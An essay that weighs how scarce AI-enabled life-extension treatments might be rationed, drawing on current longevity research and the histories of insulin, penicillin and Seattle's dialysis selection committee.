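# Who should get scarce AI-enabled life extension, and what the history of medical rationing suggests

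## What AI-enabled life extension is and how near it stands

Radical life extension means treatment that would let people live in good health for decades or more beyond today's longest lives. The longest life on record is 122 years, reached by Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997. Life extension is AI-enabled if its discovery, testing or manufacture depends heavily on AI. No such treatment exists yet, but several companies are trying to make one, and the head of at least one leading AI laboratory thinks it could come within years. If that is even partly right, the first doses may be too few or too expensive for everyone who wants them, and somebody will have to choose who gets them. Doctors and governments have faced that choice before, with insulin, penicillin, kidney dialysis, donated organs and HIV drugs.

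### Curing diseases, slowing ageing, and living for centuries

People who discuss AI and longer lives often conflate prospects that differ enormously in size. Curing a single disease greatly helps those who have it but adds surprisingly little to average lifespan. Demographers have long estimated that eliminating all cancer deaths would add only about three years to life expectancy in a rich country. Someone cured of cancer at 75 still faces a high risk of heart disease, stroke and dementia, because the risk of all these diseases rises with age. From about age 30, an adult's yearly chance of dying roughly doubles every eight years.

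A gerotherapy is a treatment that targets the biological processes of ageing rather than a single disease. If a fairly modest one halved the risk of death at every age, a treated person of 78 would have the same risk as an untreated person of 70, and would live about eight years longer on average. That would be one of the great successes in the history of medicine, but most people would still die at around 90. Adding 75 years this way would require halving the risk more than nine times, a reduction of more than 600-fold. No plausible list of cured diseases would reduce the risk that much. Radical life extension therefore requires making the risk of death rise more slowly with age.

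The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out what would follow if it flattened completely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how soon people now alive should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human mind), and for that needs a figure for the years they might gain. In developed countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Bostrom takes a rate of 0.07 per cent and supposes that rejuvenation medicine holds everybody there permanently. If the yearly risk of death is a constant m, the chance of still being alive after t years is e^(−mt), and average remaining life is the area under that curve:

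∫₀^∞ e^(−mt) dt = 1/m = 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

The estimate depends heavily on the annual death rate assumed. A rate of 0.05 per cent gives 2,000 years, and 0.08 per cent gives 1,250. The estimate is also an average with a long tail. About 7 per cent of people would die within the first century, and half within 990 years.

The flat death rate in this calculation is an assumption about what superintelligence could do. It doesn't rest on any finding about the biology of ageing, and biologists have made no such forecast. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. One could as easily call it generous, since it requires medicine to bring a 90-year-old body to the condition of a 20-year-old's and keep it there for a thousand years. Bostrom also models a much smaller gain, in which people can expect 60 more years instead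 of 40, perhaps because the underlying processes of ageing remain untouched. Anyone designing an allocation scheme should consider both cases, because a rule that ranks patients by the years they stand to gain may give sensible results when the gain is 20 years and very strange ones when it is 1,360.

### The candidate treatments

Senolytics are drugs that kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing, usually after some damage, but have not died. These cells build up with age and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. When researchers cleared them from old mice, the animals stayed healthier and lived longer. There is less evidence that senolytics help people. The company Unity Biotechnology injected one into arthritic knees and reported in 2020 that it eased pain no better than a placebo.

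mTOR inhibitors act on a protein, mTOR, through which cells adjust their growth to the supply of food. When nutrients are plentiful, mTOR drives growth; when a drug blocks it, cells turn more of their effort to breaking down and recycling worn-out parts. The best known of these drugs is rapamycin, which doctors have given to kidney transplant patients for decades to prevent rejection. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that it lengthened the lives of mice even when treatment began at 20 months, which is late middle age or worse for a mouse. But rapamycin can weaken the immune system, a price that a transplant patient has reason to pay and a healthy person may not.

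Partial cell reprogramming is the most ambitious of the candidates. Nearly every cell carries the same genes, and chemical marks on and around the DNA help determine which of them are active. The pattern of these "epigenetic" marks drifts as people age. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for work showing that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. Fully reverting cells inside a living person would be disastrous, because a nerve cell, for example, would stop being a nerve cell. Partial reprogramming switches on some of the genes for a limited time, in the hope of restoring features of a young cell while the cell keeps its function. The fear is that some cells could become cancerous (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*).

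No one has shown that any of these treatments slows ageing in human beings.

### The first human trial of partial reprogramming

The first patient received partial reprogramming in 2026. The treatment, ER-100, comes from Life Biosciences, a Boston company co-founded by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair. It uses a virus common in gene therapy to carry three of Yamanaka's four genes into the retinal cells whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Those cells do not regrow in adults, so the damage from glaucoma is permanent. As a safeguard, the genes are active only while the patient takes doxycycline, an antibiotic. In 2020 Sinclair's laboratory and its collaborators found that the same three genes regenerated neurons and reversed vision loss in mice.

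Life Biosciences (2026) announced on 9 June that it had treated the first patient. He received the injection in April in Glendale, California, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). He was in his early seventies, had lived with glaucoma for decades and could see only about half of what was in front of him. The eye suits a first attempt because it is enclosed and has a weaker immune response. Matt Kaeberlein, co-founder of a longevity company, told Ledford that side effects there are also less likely to kill.

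Results from the first three patients followed on 8 October at the annual meeting of the American Academy of Ophthalmology. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reported that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the three showed early signs of better vision. A Russian account, *Эпигенетическое восстановление нейронов сетчатки выполнили первым пациентам с глаукомой* (Лищук, 2026), gives more detail. Each patient received the lowest dose in one eye, took doxycycline for 56 days, and also took a steroid to reduce any immune reaction to the virus. The investigators recorded no serious adverse events. In a visual-field test, which measures the faintest light a person can detect at each of many points, two patients improved by more than four decibels at 28 per cent or more of the points. The trial's safety monitoring board recommended tripling the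 dose.

This is decent evidence that a low dose does no early harm. It is weak evidence of restored sight, because there were three patients and no randomised comparison group, everyone knew who had received the treatment, and scores on visual-field tests vary between visits and often rise with practice. It has no bearing on lifespan. Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, chief scientific officer of Life Biosciences, told Ledford that the company was taking on one age-related disease at a time and was not attempting whole-body rejuvenation. Pete Williams, a neurobiologist in Melbourne, thought the bigger questions were whether the modified cells are truly younger and whether the method could ever lengthen lives.

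### What AI speeds up and what stays slow

ER-100 came from laboratory work that predates today's AI models, but researchers now use AI in the same line of research. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company in which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had invested, described redesigned versions of two of Yamanaka's proteins. A language model trained on biological data proposed the changes. In human cells in a dish, the new versions raised markers of reprogramming more than fiftyfold over the natural ones. This is a real gain in protein design but still far from a treatment, since stronger reprogramming may also increase the risk of cancer.

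Researchers also use AI to design drugs. Insilico Medicine used it to pick a target for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that acts on that target. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained a little lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost some. AI helps researchers analyse trial data too. Machine-learning models known as ageing clocks estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. If a clock could reliably predict who will live longer, researchers could test a gerotherapy in months. But they would first need a long trial, of the kind the clock is meant to replace, to learn whether a drug that lowers the clock's estimate also postpones death.

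ER-100 shows how long such trials take. A copy of its registry entry, Tundra Space's *A Phase 1 Single Dose Study to Evaluate the Safety and Tolerability*, lists 18 participants aged 40 to 85, each followed for up to five years, and a completion date of March 2032. That is twelve years after the mouse result, and this phase exists mainly to look for harm. In Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, pharmaceutical executives and doctors say more generally that AI cannot bypass drug development, clinical trials and regulatory approval. They are right about the sequence of steps, but perhaps too pessimistic about how long they take together. Most drug candidates fail in human trials, so an AI system that picked better candidates would save years even if each trial took as long as before.

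Showing that a powerful gerotherapy works might also take less time than one would guess. In rich countries, about 2 in 100 people aged 70 die each year. If a trial gave 1,500 people of that age the drug and another 1,500 a placebo, about 150 in the placebo group would die within five years. If the drug halved the risk of death, about 75 in the treated group would die, a gap that chance would be very unlikely to explain. But the trial could not show whether the effect lasts 50 years or whether the drug helps people aged 40. The first officials to ration a gerotherapy would therefore know that it helps old people in the short term, but not whether it adds eight years of life or 80, or whether it benefits younger people at all.

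AI can design a therapy long before any factory can make millions of doses. The first ER-100 patients received 2 × 10¹¹ virus particles in one eye. Zolgensma, a gene therapy infused into the blood of infants with a muscle-wasting disease, uses about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ particles per kilogram of body weight. At that rate, a 70-kilogram adult would need nearly 40,000 times the ER-100 dose. A whole-body treatment may not need a virus, however, and a pill would be far easier to make and ship.

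### Amodei's forecast and its critics

The best-known forecast of AI-enabled life extension comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined AI compressing a century of biological progress into five to ten years. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists the essay's hopes, which include treating or preventing nearly all infectious and inherited disease and eliminating most cancers. Amodei also argued that since life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, another doubling, to 150, would be "on trend" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*). PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reported that at Davos in January 2025 he called a doubling "not at all crazy" and said that with AI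 it might come in five to ten years.

Amodei's latest forecast is narrower because it concerns diseases rather than lifespan. In a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares, the chief executive said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness could be things of the past in under ten years, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026). *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and a number of doctors called that timetable impossible. The forecast also warrants some caution because Amodei was addressing potential buyers of the company's shares. Even if all of it came true, average lifespan would rise by many years but still fall far short of 150.

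The appeal to past trends is the weak part of the case for a doubling. Much of the twentieth century's gain came from preventing children's deaths from infections, and that gain cannot be repeated once few children die. In 2024, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with very long-lived populations, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed. They estimated that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100 in this century unless medicine finds a way to slow ageing markedly. Amodei thinks AI will enable medicine to do so. The existing evidence cannot settle whether he is right, because the demographic record covers only years in which nobody had a gerotherapy that worked, and an eye trial has reported on only three patients.

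### The question of who goes first

We should think about rationing before the science is settled, because people have usually had to invent the rules in a hurry, with patients already waiting. A few terms recur in this history. Allocation, or rationing, means deciding who gets a treatment when not everyone who could benefit will get it. Medical need is how badly off a patient will be, or how soon the patient will die, without treatment. Social worth is a person's supposed value to others, through a job, a family role or public service, when it is used as a reason to give them care. Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, are years of life multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 for health, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as seven QALYs.

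Committees, doctors and governments worked out their rationing rules for diseases that most people did not have. Because everybody ages, nearly every adult would be a possible patient for a treatment against ageing, including the people who write the rules and those with the money or power to ignore them. Which of the old rules would still make sense for such a treatment, and which could anyone enforce?

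## Finding out why a treatment is scarce

The right way to share out a treatment depends on why it is scarce, so anyone designing an allocation scheme should find that out first. If a factory is already making every dose it can, more government money only changes who gets the doses, at least until someone builds a second factory. If the factory is half idle because patients can't pay, the same money ends the shortage, and a committee ranking patients is working on the wrong problem.

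### Four causes of scarcity

Scarcity is supply-limited when money cannot soon remove it because nobody can make or find the thing fast enough, as with organs for transplant. It is money-limited when manufacturers could make more at a known cost if someone paid. Kidney dialysis in the 1960s was scarce largely for lack of money. So, in part, was the tuberculosis drug streptomycin in post-war Britain, which lacked the dollars to import it. The distinction blurs over time, since money can pay for new factories. One practical test is how long it would take for an extra billion dollars to produce an extra dose. If it would take ten years, somebody will have to choose among patients in the meantime.

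A treatment can also be scarce because a patent or secrecy keeps others from making it. A patent lets its owner exclude competitors for about 20 years. If the only seller charges more than patients can pay, they may go without a drug that is cheap to make. As an example of secrecy, *The Discovery of Penicillin* recounts how German officials asked Dutch and French laboratories for the mould that makes the drug, and both handed over strains that made none. In the United States, by contrast, more than twenty companies exchanged technical information freely, which greatly sped up manufacture, according to *Alexander Fleming*, an article on the drug's discoverer.

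Finally, there may be plenty of the drug but too few trained staff or clinics to provide it. Building more factories or cancelling a patent would not relieve this shortage.

### Insulin in 1922 and 1923

Insulin has been scarce for all of these reasons at one time or another, but at first the problem was almost entirely limited supply. Before 1922 a child with type 1 diabetes, in which the body stops making insulin, usually died within a few years, and doctors could only delay death with a near-starvation diet. On 23 January 1922 a team at the University of Toronto injected a 14-year-old, Leonard Thompson, with a purified extract of cattle pancreas, and his blood sugar fell steeply. Six more patients were treated in February. Then the team's biochemist, James Collip, tried to make larger batches, but none worked, and when he went back to his old method, that failed too.

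The Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *VII. Resurrections in Toronto* describes the insulin "famine" that followed, from about early March to mid-May. One patient died when the supply ran out. Thompson and others survived by going back to their diets.

Even a working method yielded little insulin. Collip's process gave 15 to 40 units per kilogram of beef pancreas (Beran, Gale and Yudkin, 2022, *The insulin market reaches 100*). The average patient needed 15 to 20 units a day, according to the University of Toronto's history of its Connaught Laboratories, which made the drug. Each patient therefore needed the insulin from about 0.4 to 1.3 kilograms of pancreas every day, for life. In May the university brought in the American drug company Eli Lilly. In a letter of 26 July, included in the Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *The Manufacture of Insulin*, the company's president promised Banting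 500 units a week, enough to keep about four average patients alive.

Toronto's doctors chose the sickest patients for insulin. Most of what they made in late May went to James Havens, a dying young man in Rochester, New York, whose physician had pleaded for him with unusual eloquence. Banting told the uncle of five-year-old Theodore Ryder to bring the boy in September. The uncle, a doctor, replied that Ryder would be dead by then, and the boy had his first injection on 10 July, when he weighed 26 pounds.

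This rule was defensible because anyone who could survive a few more months on the diet would probably live to see the shortage end. But it applied only to patients Banting had heard about. Havens had an eloquent physician and a father who had sat in Congress, and Ryder had his uncle. Thousands of other children were starving in 1922 under doctors who didn't know whom to write to or who wrote less persuasive letters.

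### The case of Elizabeth Hughes

On the day Ryder got his first injection, Banting wrote to the wife of Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, and refused to treat their daughter Elizabeth. She was 14 and had lived on a starvation diet for three years. Five weeks later he changed his mind. He examined her on 16 August, when she weighed 45 pounds and could hardly walk. Riedlinger's account of Banting's patients dates her first injection to the next day.

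Many people have suspected that Banting took her on because of her father's position. *Rediscovering the First Miracle Drug*, a 2010 New York Times article, presumes that "higher powers" intervened or that Hughes himself used his influence. There is some circumstantial evidence for this. Her physician, Frederick Allen, wrote to Banting about her case on 12 August 1922, four days before the examination. Banting also wrote to Charles Hughes that year, seeking the Secretary's support for the American patent application on insulin. The date on the catalogue record is garbled, so it doesn't show whether he asked before or after he took the girl on.

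Banting may also have accepted Elizabeth Hughes because he had more insulin in August than in July. Lilly had begun shipping usable insulin to Toronto in early July, and the promise of 500 units a week came between the refusal and the acceptance. In a letter of 22 August, quoted by the Canadian diabetes group Connected in Motion, Elizabeth told her mother that Banting had three "outside patients" and enough insulin to keep all three on the same batch for a month or so. She qualified for treatment by any medical standard, and proving favouritism would require knowing which equally sick children he turned away that month. Most likely, the growing supply allowed him to take another patient, and her family's standing helped get her chosen.

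Hughes lived until 1981 and Ryder until 1993, according to Lewis and Brubaker (2021), two diabetes researchers in Toronto. Each gained more than half a century of life from Banting's decision to treat them, which he made within a few weeks and based largely on letters.

### How the insulin shortage ended, and what replaced it

The shortage ended because of a discovery in chemistry. In the autumn of 1922 George Walden, a chemist at Lilly, found that at a certain acidity insulin carries no net electric charge and drops out of solution in a much purer form. Beran and colleagues put the gain in yield at 10- to 100-fold. A team in St. Louis had found the same thing independently. The University of Toronto, which held the original patents, required every licensed manufacturer to share its own patents, so no single company could keep the improvement to itself. By November 1923 the Connaught Laboratories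 were making 250,000 units a week, enough for about 2,000 patients. A year earlier the diabetes clinic at Toronto General Hospital had treated little more than fifty, according to *The Nobel Prize of Physiology or Medicine, 1923*.

Other causes of scarcity then became more important. By the spring of 1923 Connaught had a surplus that it could not distribute across Canada, because a wrong dose could kill and doctors in other provinces still had to come to Toronto to learn how to use insulin safely. In Britain people were already arguing about the price. The Hokitika Guardian's *Dr Banting on Insulin* (1923) reported a call in the House of Commons for the health ministry to control the supply so that diabetics could get it more cheaply.

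A century later the problem is mostly price and distribution. Beran and colleagues cite an estimate that a 1,000-unit vial of human insulin costs between $2.28 and $3.37 to make, so a typical year's supply should cost less than $71, including a fair profit. Yet the price of one modified insulin in the United States rose from $21 a vial in 1999 to $322 in 2019. Lilly, which sells it, cut the list price by 70 per cent in 2023 without finding a new way to make the drug. Lewis and Brubaker report that about half of the people worldwide who need insulin lack access to it. Applying Banting's rule and sending the available vials to the sickest would be absurd, because manufacturers could make enough for everyone.

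### Penicillin in the United States from 1942 to 1944

Penicillin, which kills many of the bacteria that infect wounds and blood, was even scarcer at first. In 1941 the United States had too little to treat one patient, and in 1942 probably too little for a hundred, according to *Certification of Antibiotics*, an official account by Welch, the head of the government's antibiotics division. Manufacturers grew the mould in small flasks, and a few stray bacteria could destroy a whole batch within hours.

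The government gave soldiers priority for penicillin. From July 1943 the War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, assigned the whole supply to the Army, the Navy and the Public Health Service, except for a portion for research. Civilians could get the drug only from the research portion, and only with the consent of Chester Keefer, a Boston professor of medicine who chaired a National Research Council committee. The University of Pennsylvania's *Penicillin and the American Public* reports that until the middle of 1943 the committee supplied just 22 specialists. They could use penicillin only against staphylococcal infections and certain streptococcal and pneumococcal ones, and only after the older sulfa drugs had failed. Army doctors also wanted to know more about these infections. So a civilian's chances depended on the germ and on what doctors might learn from the case,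 while the patient's job and family officially did not count.

Many people who wrote in assumed otherwise. In November 1943 a Baltimore woman asked President Roosevelt for penicillin for her husband and pointed out that she had given the country two sons, one in the Army Air Corps and one in the Navy. Others stressed their own war work.

Appealing through a newspaper worked better than writing letters at least once. In the summer of 1943, a father telephoned the New York Journal-American because his baby daughter Patricia was dying of a staphylococcal blood infection. The city editor persuaded an official of the War Production Board to release some penicillin, and four hours later a newspaper car with a police escort delivered it to the hospital. She was much better the next morning, according to Time's *Medicine* column. Many people then sent requests to the Board, the Army and the White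 House, but nearly all of them failed. Marie Barker, a 19-year-old from Chicago who was engaged to a soldier, appealed to Eleanor Roosevelt. Doctors refused to give her penicillin because the infection had reached her heart, and she died.

Barker's story was in the newspapers too, so the two cases don't prove that publicity overrode the rules. Patricia had one of the infections on Keefer's list. The editor's call seems to have helped her in roughly the way a prominent family helped Elizabeth Hughes, by bringing a patient who already qualified to the attention of someone who could approve treatment.

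The committee refused penicillin for heart infections as ineffective partly because it could not spare enough to find out whether the drug worked, which shows how closely a medical criterion can depend on supply. Early results had been poor, and doctors thought a proper attempt might take around 5 million units, compared with about 1 million for a severe blood infection. One heart patient would therefore have used as much penicillin as five patients with better prospects. In November 1944, Bloomfield, Armstrong and Kirby explained in *The Treatment of Subacute Bacterial Endocarditis with Penicillin* that the committee had always planned to try again once it had more of the drug. By then other doctors had reported improvement in some patients and possible cures in a few.

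Keefer and A. N. Richards, who headed the government's medical research committee, tried to limit what the public heard about penicillin. Richards thought it cruel to raise hopes when nearly all of the drug was going to the wounded. His motive was humane, but the size of the supply was a military secret, so a family Keefer turned down could not check whether the drug was as scarce as he said.

### The output figures that ended penicillin rationing

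The breakthrough came in manufacturing. Scientists at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, bred better strains of the mould, fed it on a by-product of corn milling, and learned to grow it throughout a stirred tank. HistoryNet reports that one of the best strains came from a rotting cantaloupe. Time's *Science* column reported in 1944 that American plants had made 100 billion units that May, 250 times as much as a year before. At a million units each, this was enough to treat 100,000 severe blood infections, compared with 400 in May 1943. Welch puts production at 29 pounds in 1943, 3,200 in 1944 and 14,000 in 1945.

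Officials loosened the rules in steps. In May 1944 the Board allowed limited sales of penicillin through selected hospitals. A wartime account reproduced by Kaiser Permanente (2014) says the three hospitals with the most patients in its area got a supply. Staff at each hospital could then decide which patients needed it. By July there were 2,000 such hospitals. In March 1945, twenty months after the Board had taken control, penicillin went on ordinary sale.

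Rationing might have ended sooner if demand had not grown. In January 1944 officials predicted that supply would meet every need by June, but doctors found new uses for the drug faster than manufacturers found new ways to make it. Planners for a gerotherapy should expect demand to grow in the same way, because healthy people of 50 will soon ask for a drug that regulators approve for frail people of 80.

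### How long a shortage would last

Suppose that manufacturers make one million courses of a gerotherapy in the first year, that each person needs only one, and that three billion adults want it. If yearly output grows by a factor g, the total number of courses made by the end of year n, in millions, is

1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹ = (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

If output doubles every year, the total is 2,047 million after eleven years and 4,095 million after twelve, so the last of the three billion people get their course during the twelfth year. If output grows by 20 per cent a year, the total is only 2,948 million after 35 years, so the last people wait until the thirty-sixth.

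About 62 million people die each year worldwide. That figure gives a sense of scale, although some of them are children and many others die of causes that no gerotherapy would prevent.

| Growth in yearly output | Yearly output first exceeds yearly deaths | All three billion have had one course | Output can give all three billion a course every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Year 7 | Year 12 | Year 13 |
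| 20 per cent | Year 24 | Year 36 | Year 45 |

Even with doubling, about 370 million people would die in the first six years, while manufacturers made 63 million courses. The slower growth rate would add 24 years of waiting, during which about 1.5 billion people would die. No rule for ranking patients could make up for that delay, so a government with limited money and attention might do more good by speeding up production than by perfecting its list of priorities. The list would still determine whether someone who would otherwise die in year three is treated in time.

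American penicillin production rose 110-fold in one year and more than fourfold in the next, then nearly doubled each year until 1951. If the treatment's output grew that fast, everyone in the example would have a course by the fifth year. But a hundredfold increase is far easier from 29 pounds of a drug than from a million courses, and a wartime government backed penicillin production. Even with ten million courses in the first year, if output doubled yearly, the last people would still wait until the ninth year.

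### Diagnosing scarcity in life extension

A pill made by ordinary chemistry would probably be in short supply for only a few years. The weight-loss drug semaglutide, which is harder to make than most pills, was on the US government's shortage list from 2022 until early 2025. Once manufacturers could meet demand, a new pill would be scarce mainly because of its patent, perhaps for another decade or more. Governments could shorten the wait by buying in bulk or licensing other manufacturers. Rapamycin is already out of patent, so its cost would hardly be an obstacle if it turned out to slow human ageing.

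A personalised gene therapy would be scarce for longer. If technicians had to prepare and test a separate batch for each patient, the thousandth patient would need nearly as much work as the first, and a bigger tank would not help. Output would grow only as fast as companies could build laboratories and train staff, which is much closer to 20 per cent a year than to doubling. Extra money would increase capacity slowly, and patients would need a fair order of treatment for decades. The best hope would be a method that made personal batches unnecessary. Walden's discovery and the Peoria tanks were improvements of about that size. AI might find the next one sooner, but people would still have to build the plants and prove the product safe.

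Staff would limit the supply of a procedure that had to be repeated in a clinic. If each of three billion adults needed two hours of a nurse's time every three months, the work would occupy about 15 million full-time nurses, or half the world's nurses. Governments could train more, but that takes years, and until then every nurse who moved to a longevity clinic would leave other patients without one. As with insulin, each person who started the treatment would go on needing it. Patients accepted in the first year would still be filling appointments in the tenth, and whoever ran the scheme would have to decide whether they keep their places for life or eventually give them up to people who have had no treatment.

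## Choosing who decides, a committee or the doctors

In 1961, doctors in Seattle had a new treatment for kidney failure that patients would need for life, and they would soon have room for about ten people. They asked seven members of the public to choose the patients. A few years later, British doctors faced a similar shortage and chose the patients themselves, usually without telling them that there was a choice to make.

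### Scribner's shunt and the first places

Kidneys clear waste from the blood, and someone whose kidneys stop working dies within days or weeks. A dialysis machine can remove the waste instead by passing the blood along a membrane that lets the waste through. But in the 1950s each connection to the machine ruined an artery and a vein, so doctors used it only for patients whose kidneys were likely to recover after a few sessions. Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine at the University of Washington, woke one night in 1960 with the idea of leaving a U-shaped tube in the patient's arm, which staff could open whenever needed. A colleague suggested making it of Teflon. On 9 March a surgeon stitched the first one into the forearm of Clyde Shields, a 39-year-old machinist who was dying. Shields's first session lasted 76 hours and he lived eleven more years, according to Sanford's *What Scribner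 Wrought* (2010), a study of how dialysis changed American health law.

After treating four patients, Scribner's team stopped accepting new ones for 13 months to make the technique more reliable, while other physicians pleaded with them to take more. According to Shana Alexander's (1962) report in Life magazine, the team tried to escape this pressure by proposing, in an application for a $250,000 grant, that a panel of doctors screen the candidates and a committee of laymen choose among those who passed. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in a hospital basement in January 1962 with three beds. Treatment cost $15,000 a year for each patient.

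The medical screening was strict. Candidates had to be between 18 and 45, emotionally stable, and free of diabetes and other serious illness. Alexander reported that this kind of kidney disease killed about 100,000 Americans a year and that doctors thought one in 50 of them suitable for treatment. Some of the grounds for exclusion were not really medical. The doctors advised against taking children partly because the diet might stop them growing, and partly because each child accepted could mean turning away a parent.

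### How the seven members chose

The county medical society appointed a committee of a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The members worked unpaid, kept their names secret and knew the patients only by number. The doctors told them there were no guidelines, and one doctor later said, "We really dumped it on them."

The members decided against drawing straws and instead listed the factors they would weigh: age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance, future potential and references. They also limited the scheme to residents of Washington, because the state's taxpayers had helped pay for the research. That rule excluded their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

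Alexander pieced together one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates, and the Center's medical director told them to treat all five as equally urgent. One was a housewife from Walla Walla, on the far side of the state, whose husband couldn't afford to move the family to Seattle. The banker suggested starting with her, and the lawyer asked whether he meant to rule her out because she couldn't accept a place.

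The remaining candidates were a chemist, an accountant, an aircraft worker with six children and a small-business owner with three. The housewife on the committee thought the chemist and the accountant had the "highest potential of service to society", since they had the best education. But both were comfortably off, so their families would be less of a burden on others if they died. The state official objected that this would penalise people for being provident. The surgeon was impressed that the businessman was active in his church, which suggested "character and moral strength". The lawyer added that faith would also help him "endure a lingering death". The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. "How can we possibly be sure of that?" asked the surgeon. After an hour and a half they chose the aircraft worker and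 the businessman, a 37-year-old called John Myers.

Almost every fact in this discussion could count either way. The chemist's education helped his case, but the savings that came with it hurt him. Alexander concluded that a sensible candidate would father many children, throw away his money and fall ill when few other men were dying of the same disease. The members also disagreed about what to look for. The minister favoured parents of young children. The labour leader wanted patients with the willpower to keep to the treatment, because one who gave up would have wasted a place, and he took religion as a sign of willpower. The lawyer believed in rewarding contributions to society, but doubted that he would put a great painting or a symphony above the needs of a woman with six children.

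The committee members knew little about the patients they were comparing. Each patient's own physician wrote up the case, and he had no reason to ask questions whose answers might keep the patient from getting a place. Some physicians also wrote better than others, so having an eloquent doctor helped patients in Seattle, as it had helped diabetics in 1922. The members eventually agreed to hire a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist.

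The committee did at least make life easier for doctors. The surgeon told Alexander that he slept better after one of its decisions than after deciding on a patient of his own. The minister thought it was meant to protect doctors from that emotional strain. This was a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the committee chose the right patients.

### Sixty accepted and twenty refused

The committee refused fewer people than its reputation suggests. Christopher Blagg, who later ran the Center, estimated that the committee considered 80 medically suitable patients between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*. So the lay committee turned away one in four, while the doctors' criteria, if Alexander's figure is right, ruled out 49 in 50. Those criteria loosened once supply grew, as had happened with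 penicillin for heart infections. Sanford reports that half the Americans who start dialysis are now over 64, and that most have another illness such as diabetes.

The cost kept other people out. Sanford describes a 1965 television documentary in which patients had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. The small town of Shelton raised the sum for a young milkman, Buddy Franklin, with pancake breakfasts and bake sales, and the committee selected him. A veteran of the Second World War withdrew his application because he didn't want charity from his neighbours.

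The members met a candidate face to face only once. In 1963 a middle-aged Asian-American man whom they had rejected came to a meeting with his lawyer. He was over the age limit of 45, but the members were so shaken by hearing him plead for his life that they accepted him, as John Darrah, the minister, recalled three decades later in the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*. It is hard to blame them, but others over 45 who accepted the rule and stayed at home got no such exception.

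The committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, when state money, private insurance and donations could pay for everyone the doctors considered eligible. A 1972 federal law then made such committees unnecessary nationwide.

### The charge that the committee rewarded conformity

The most influential attack came from David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier in the UCLA Law Review in 1968. They thought the published accounts showed committee members judging human worth by a "middle-class suburban value system", as Sanford quotes them. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Thoreau, the American writer, never married, lived for two years in a cabin by a pond and went to jail for refusing to pay a tax, so he would have had trouble finding people to vouch for him.

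There is some evidence for the charge. The Los Angeles Times reports that doctors and ethicists who later examined the choices found that middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance. Darrah said the members were never conscious of a bias, but that given who they were, "of course we would tend in that direction". But Nancy Spaeth (2015), in *Feeling Thankful*, recalls that she was an unmarried student when the committee chose her in 1966, though her mother had good insurance. Darrah also argued against a proposal to bar people with criminal records, and it went no further. Nobody can say how large the bias was, because there were only about twenty refusals and no published reasons for them.

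Sanders and Dukeminier's second objection holds even if the committee members were perfectly fair-minded. They granted that the doctors and the committee could have wide discretion while dialysis was an experiment, since researchers may reasonably pick patients who will give the experiment a good chance. The banker on the committee used similar reasoning to reassure himself, saying that he was choosing guinea pigs. But Sanders and Dukeminier argued that once dialysis plainly worked, patients were entitled to an open and fair procedure. They did not know which criterion was best, but thought any of those they had considered was better than comparing the social worth of whoever applied that month.

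I think they were right about this. A published rule that parents of young children come first is also a judgement about whose life matters more, but candidates can find out whether they meet it, a court can examine it, and it applies the same way all year. Under the committee's method, Myers might have lost his place if a father of seven had fallen ill in the same week.

### Rescher's defence of counting social contribution

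The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought that a selection system should count social contribution, provided it did so methodically. His 1969 article, *The Allocation of Exotic Medical Lifesaving Therapy*, proposed five considerations, which Queensborough Community College's *The Allocation of Resources* lists: the likelihood that treatment will work and the patient's life expectancy, family role, potential future contributions to society, and past services. If too many candidates remained, he would choose among them by chance.

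The best argument for including contribution is that the choice affects people other than the candidates. A hospital that holds a scarce treatment holds it on behalf of the public. Suppose it has one place and two patients with the same prognosis, and one of them is a surgeon who each year saves ten people whom nobody else could save. If the hospital tosses a coin, the surgeon has an even chance of dying, so on average five people a year die whom the surgeon would have saved. Their lives matter as much as the candidates' lives, even though no one knows their names yet, and anyone who insists on giving both candidates an equal chance ought to be able to justify disregarding them. The argument for counting past service is gratitude. If a nurse's kidneys failed because of an infection she caught from a patient, most people would feel that the public owed her something.

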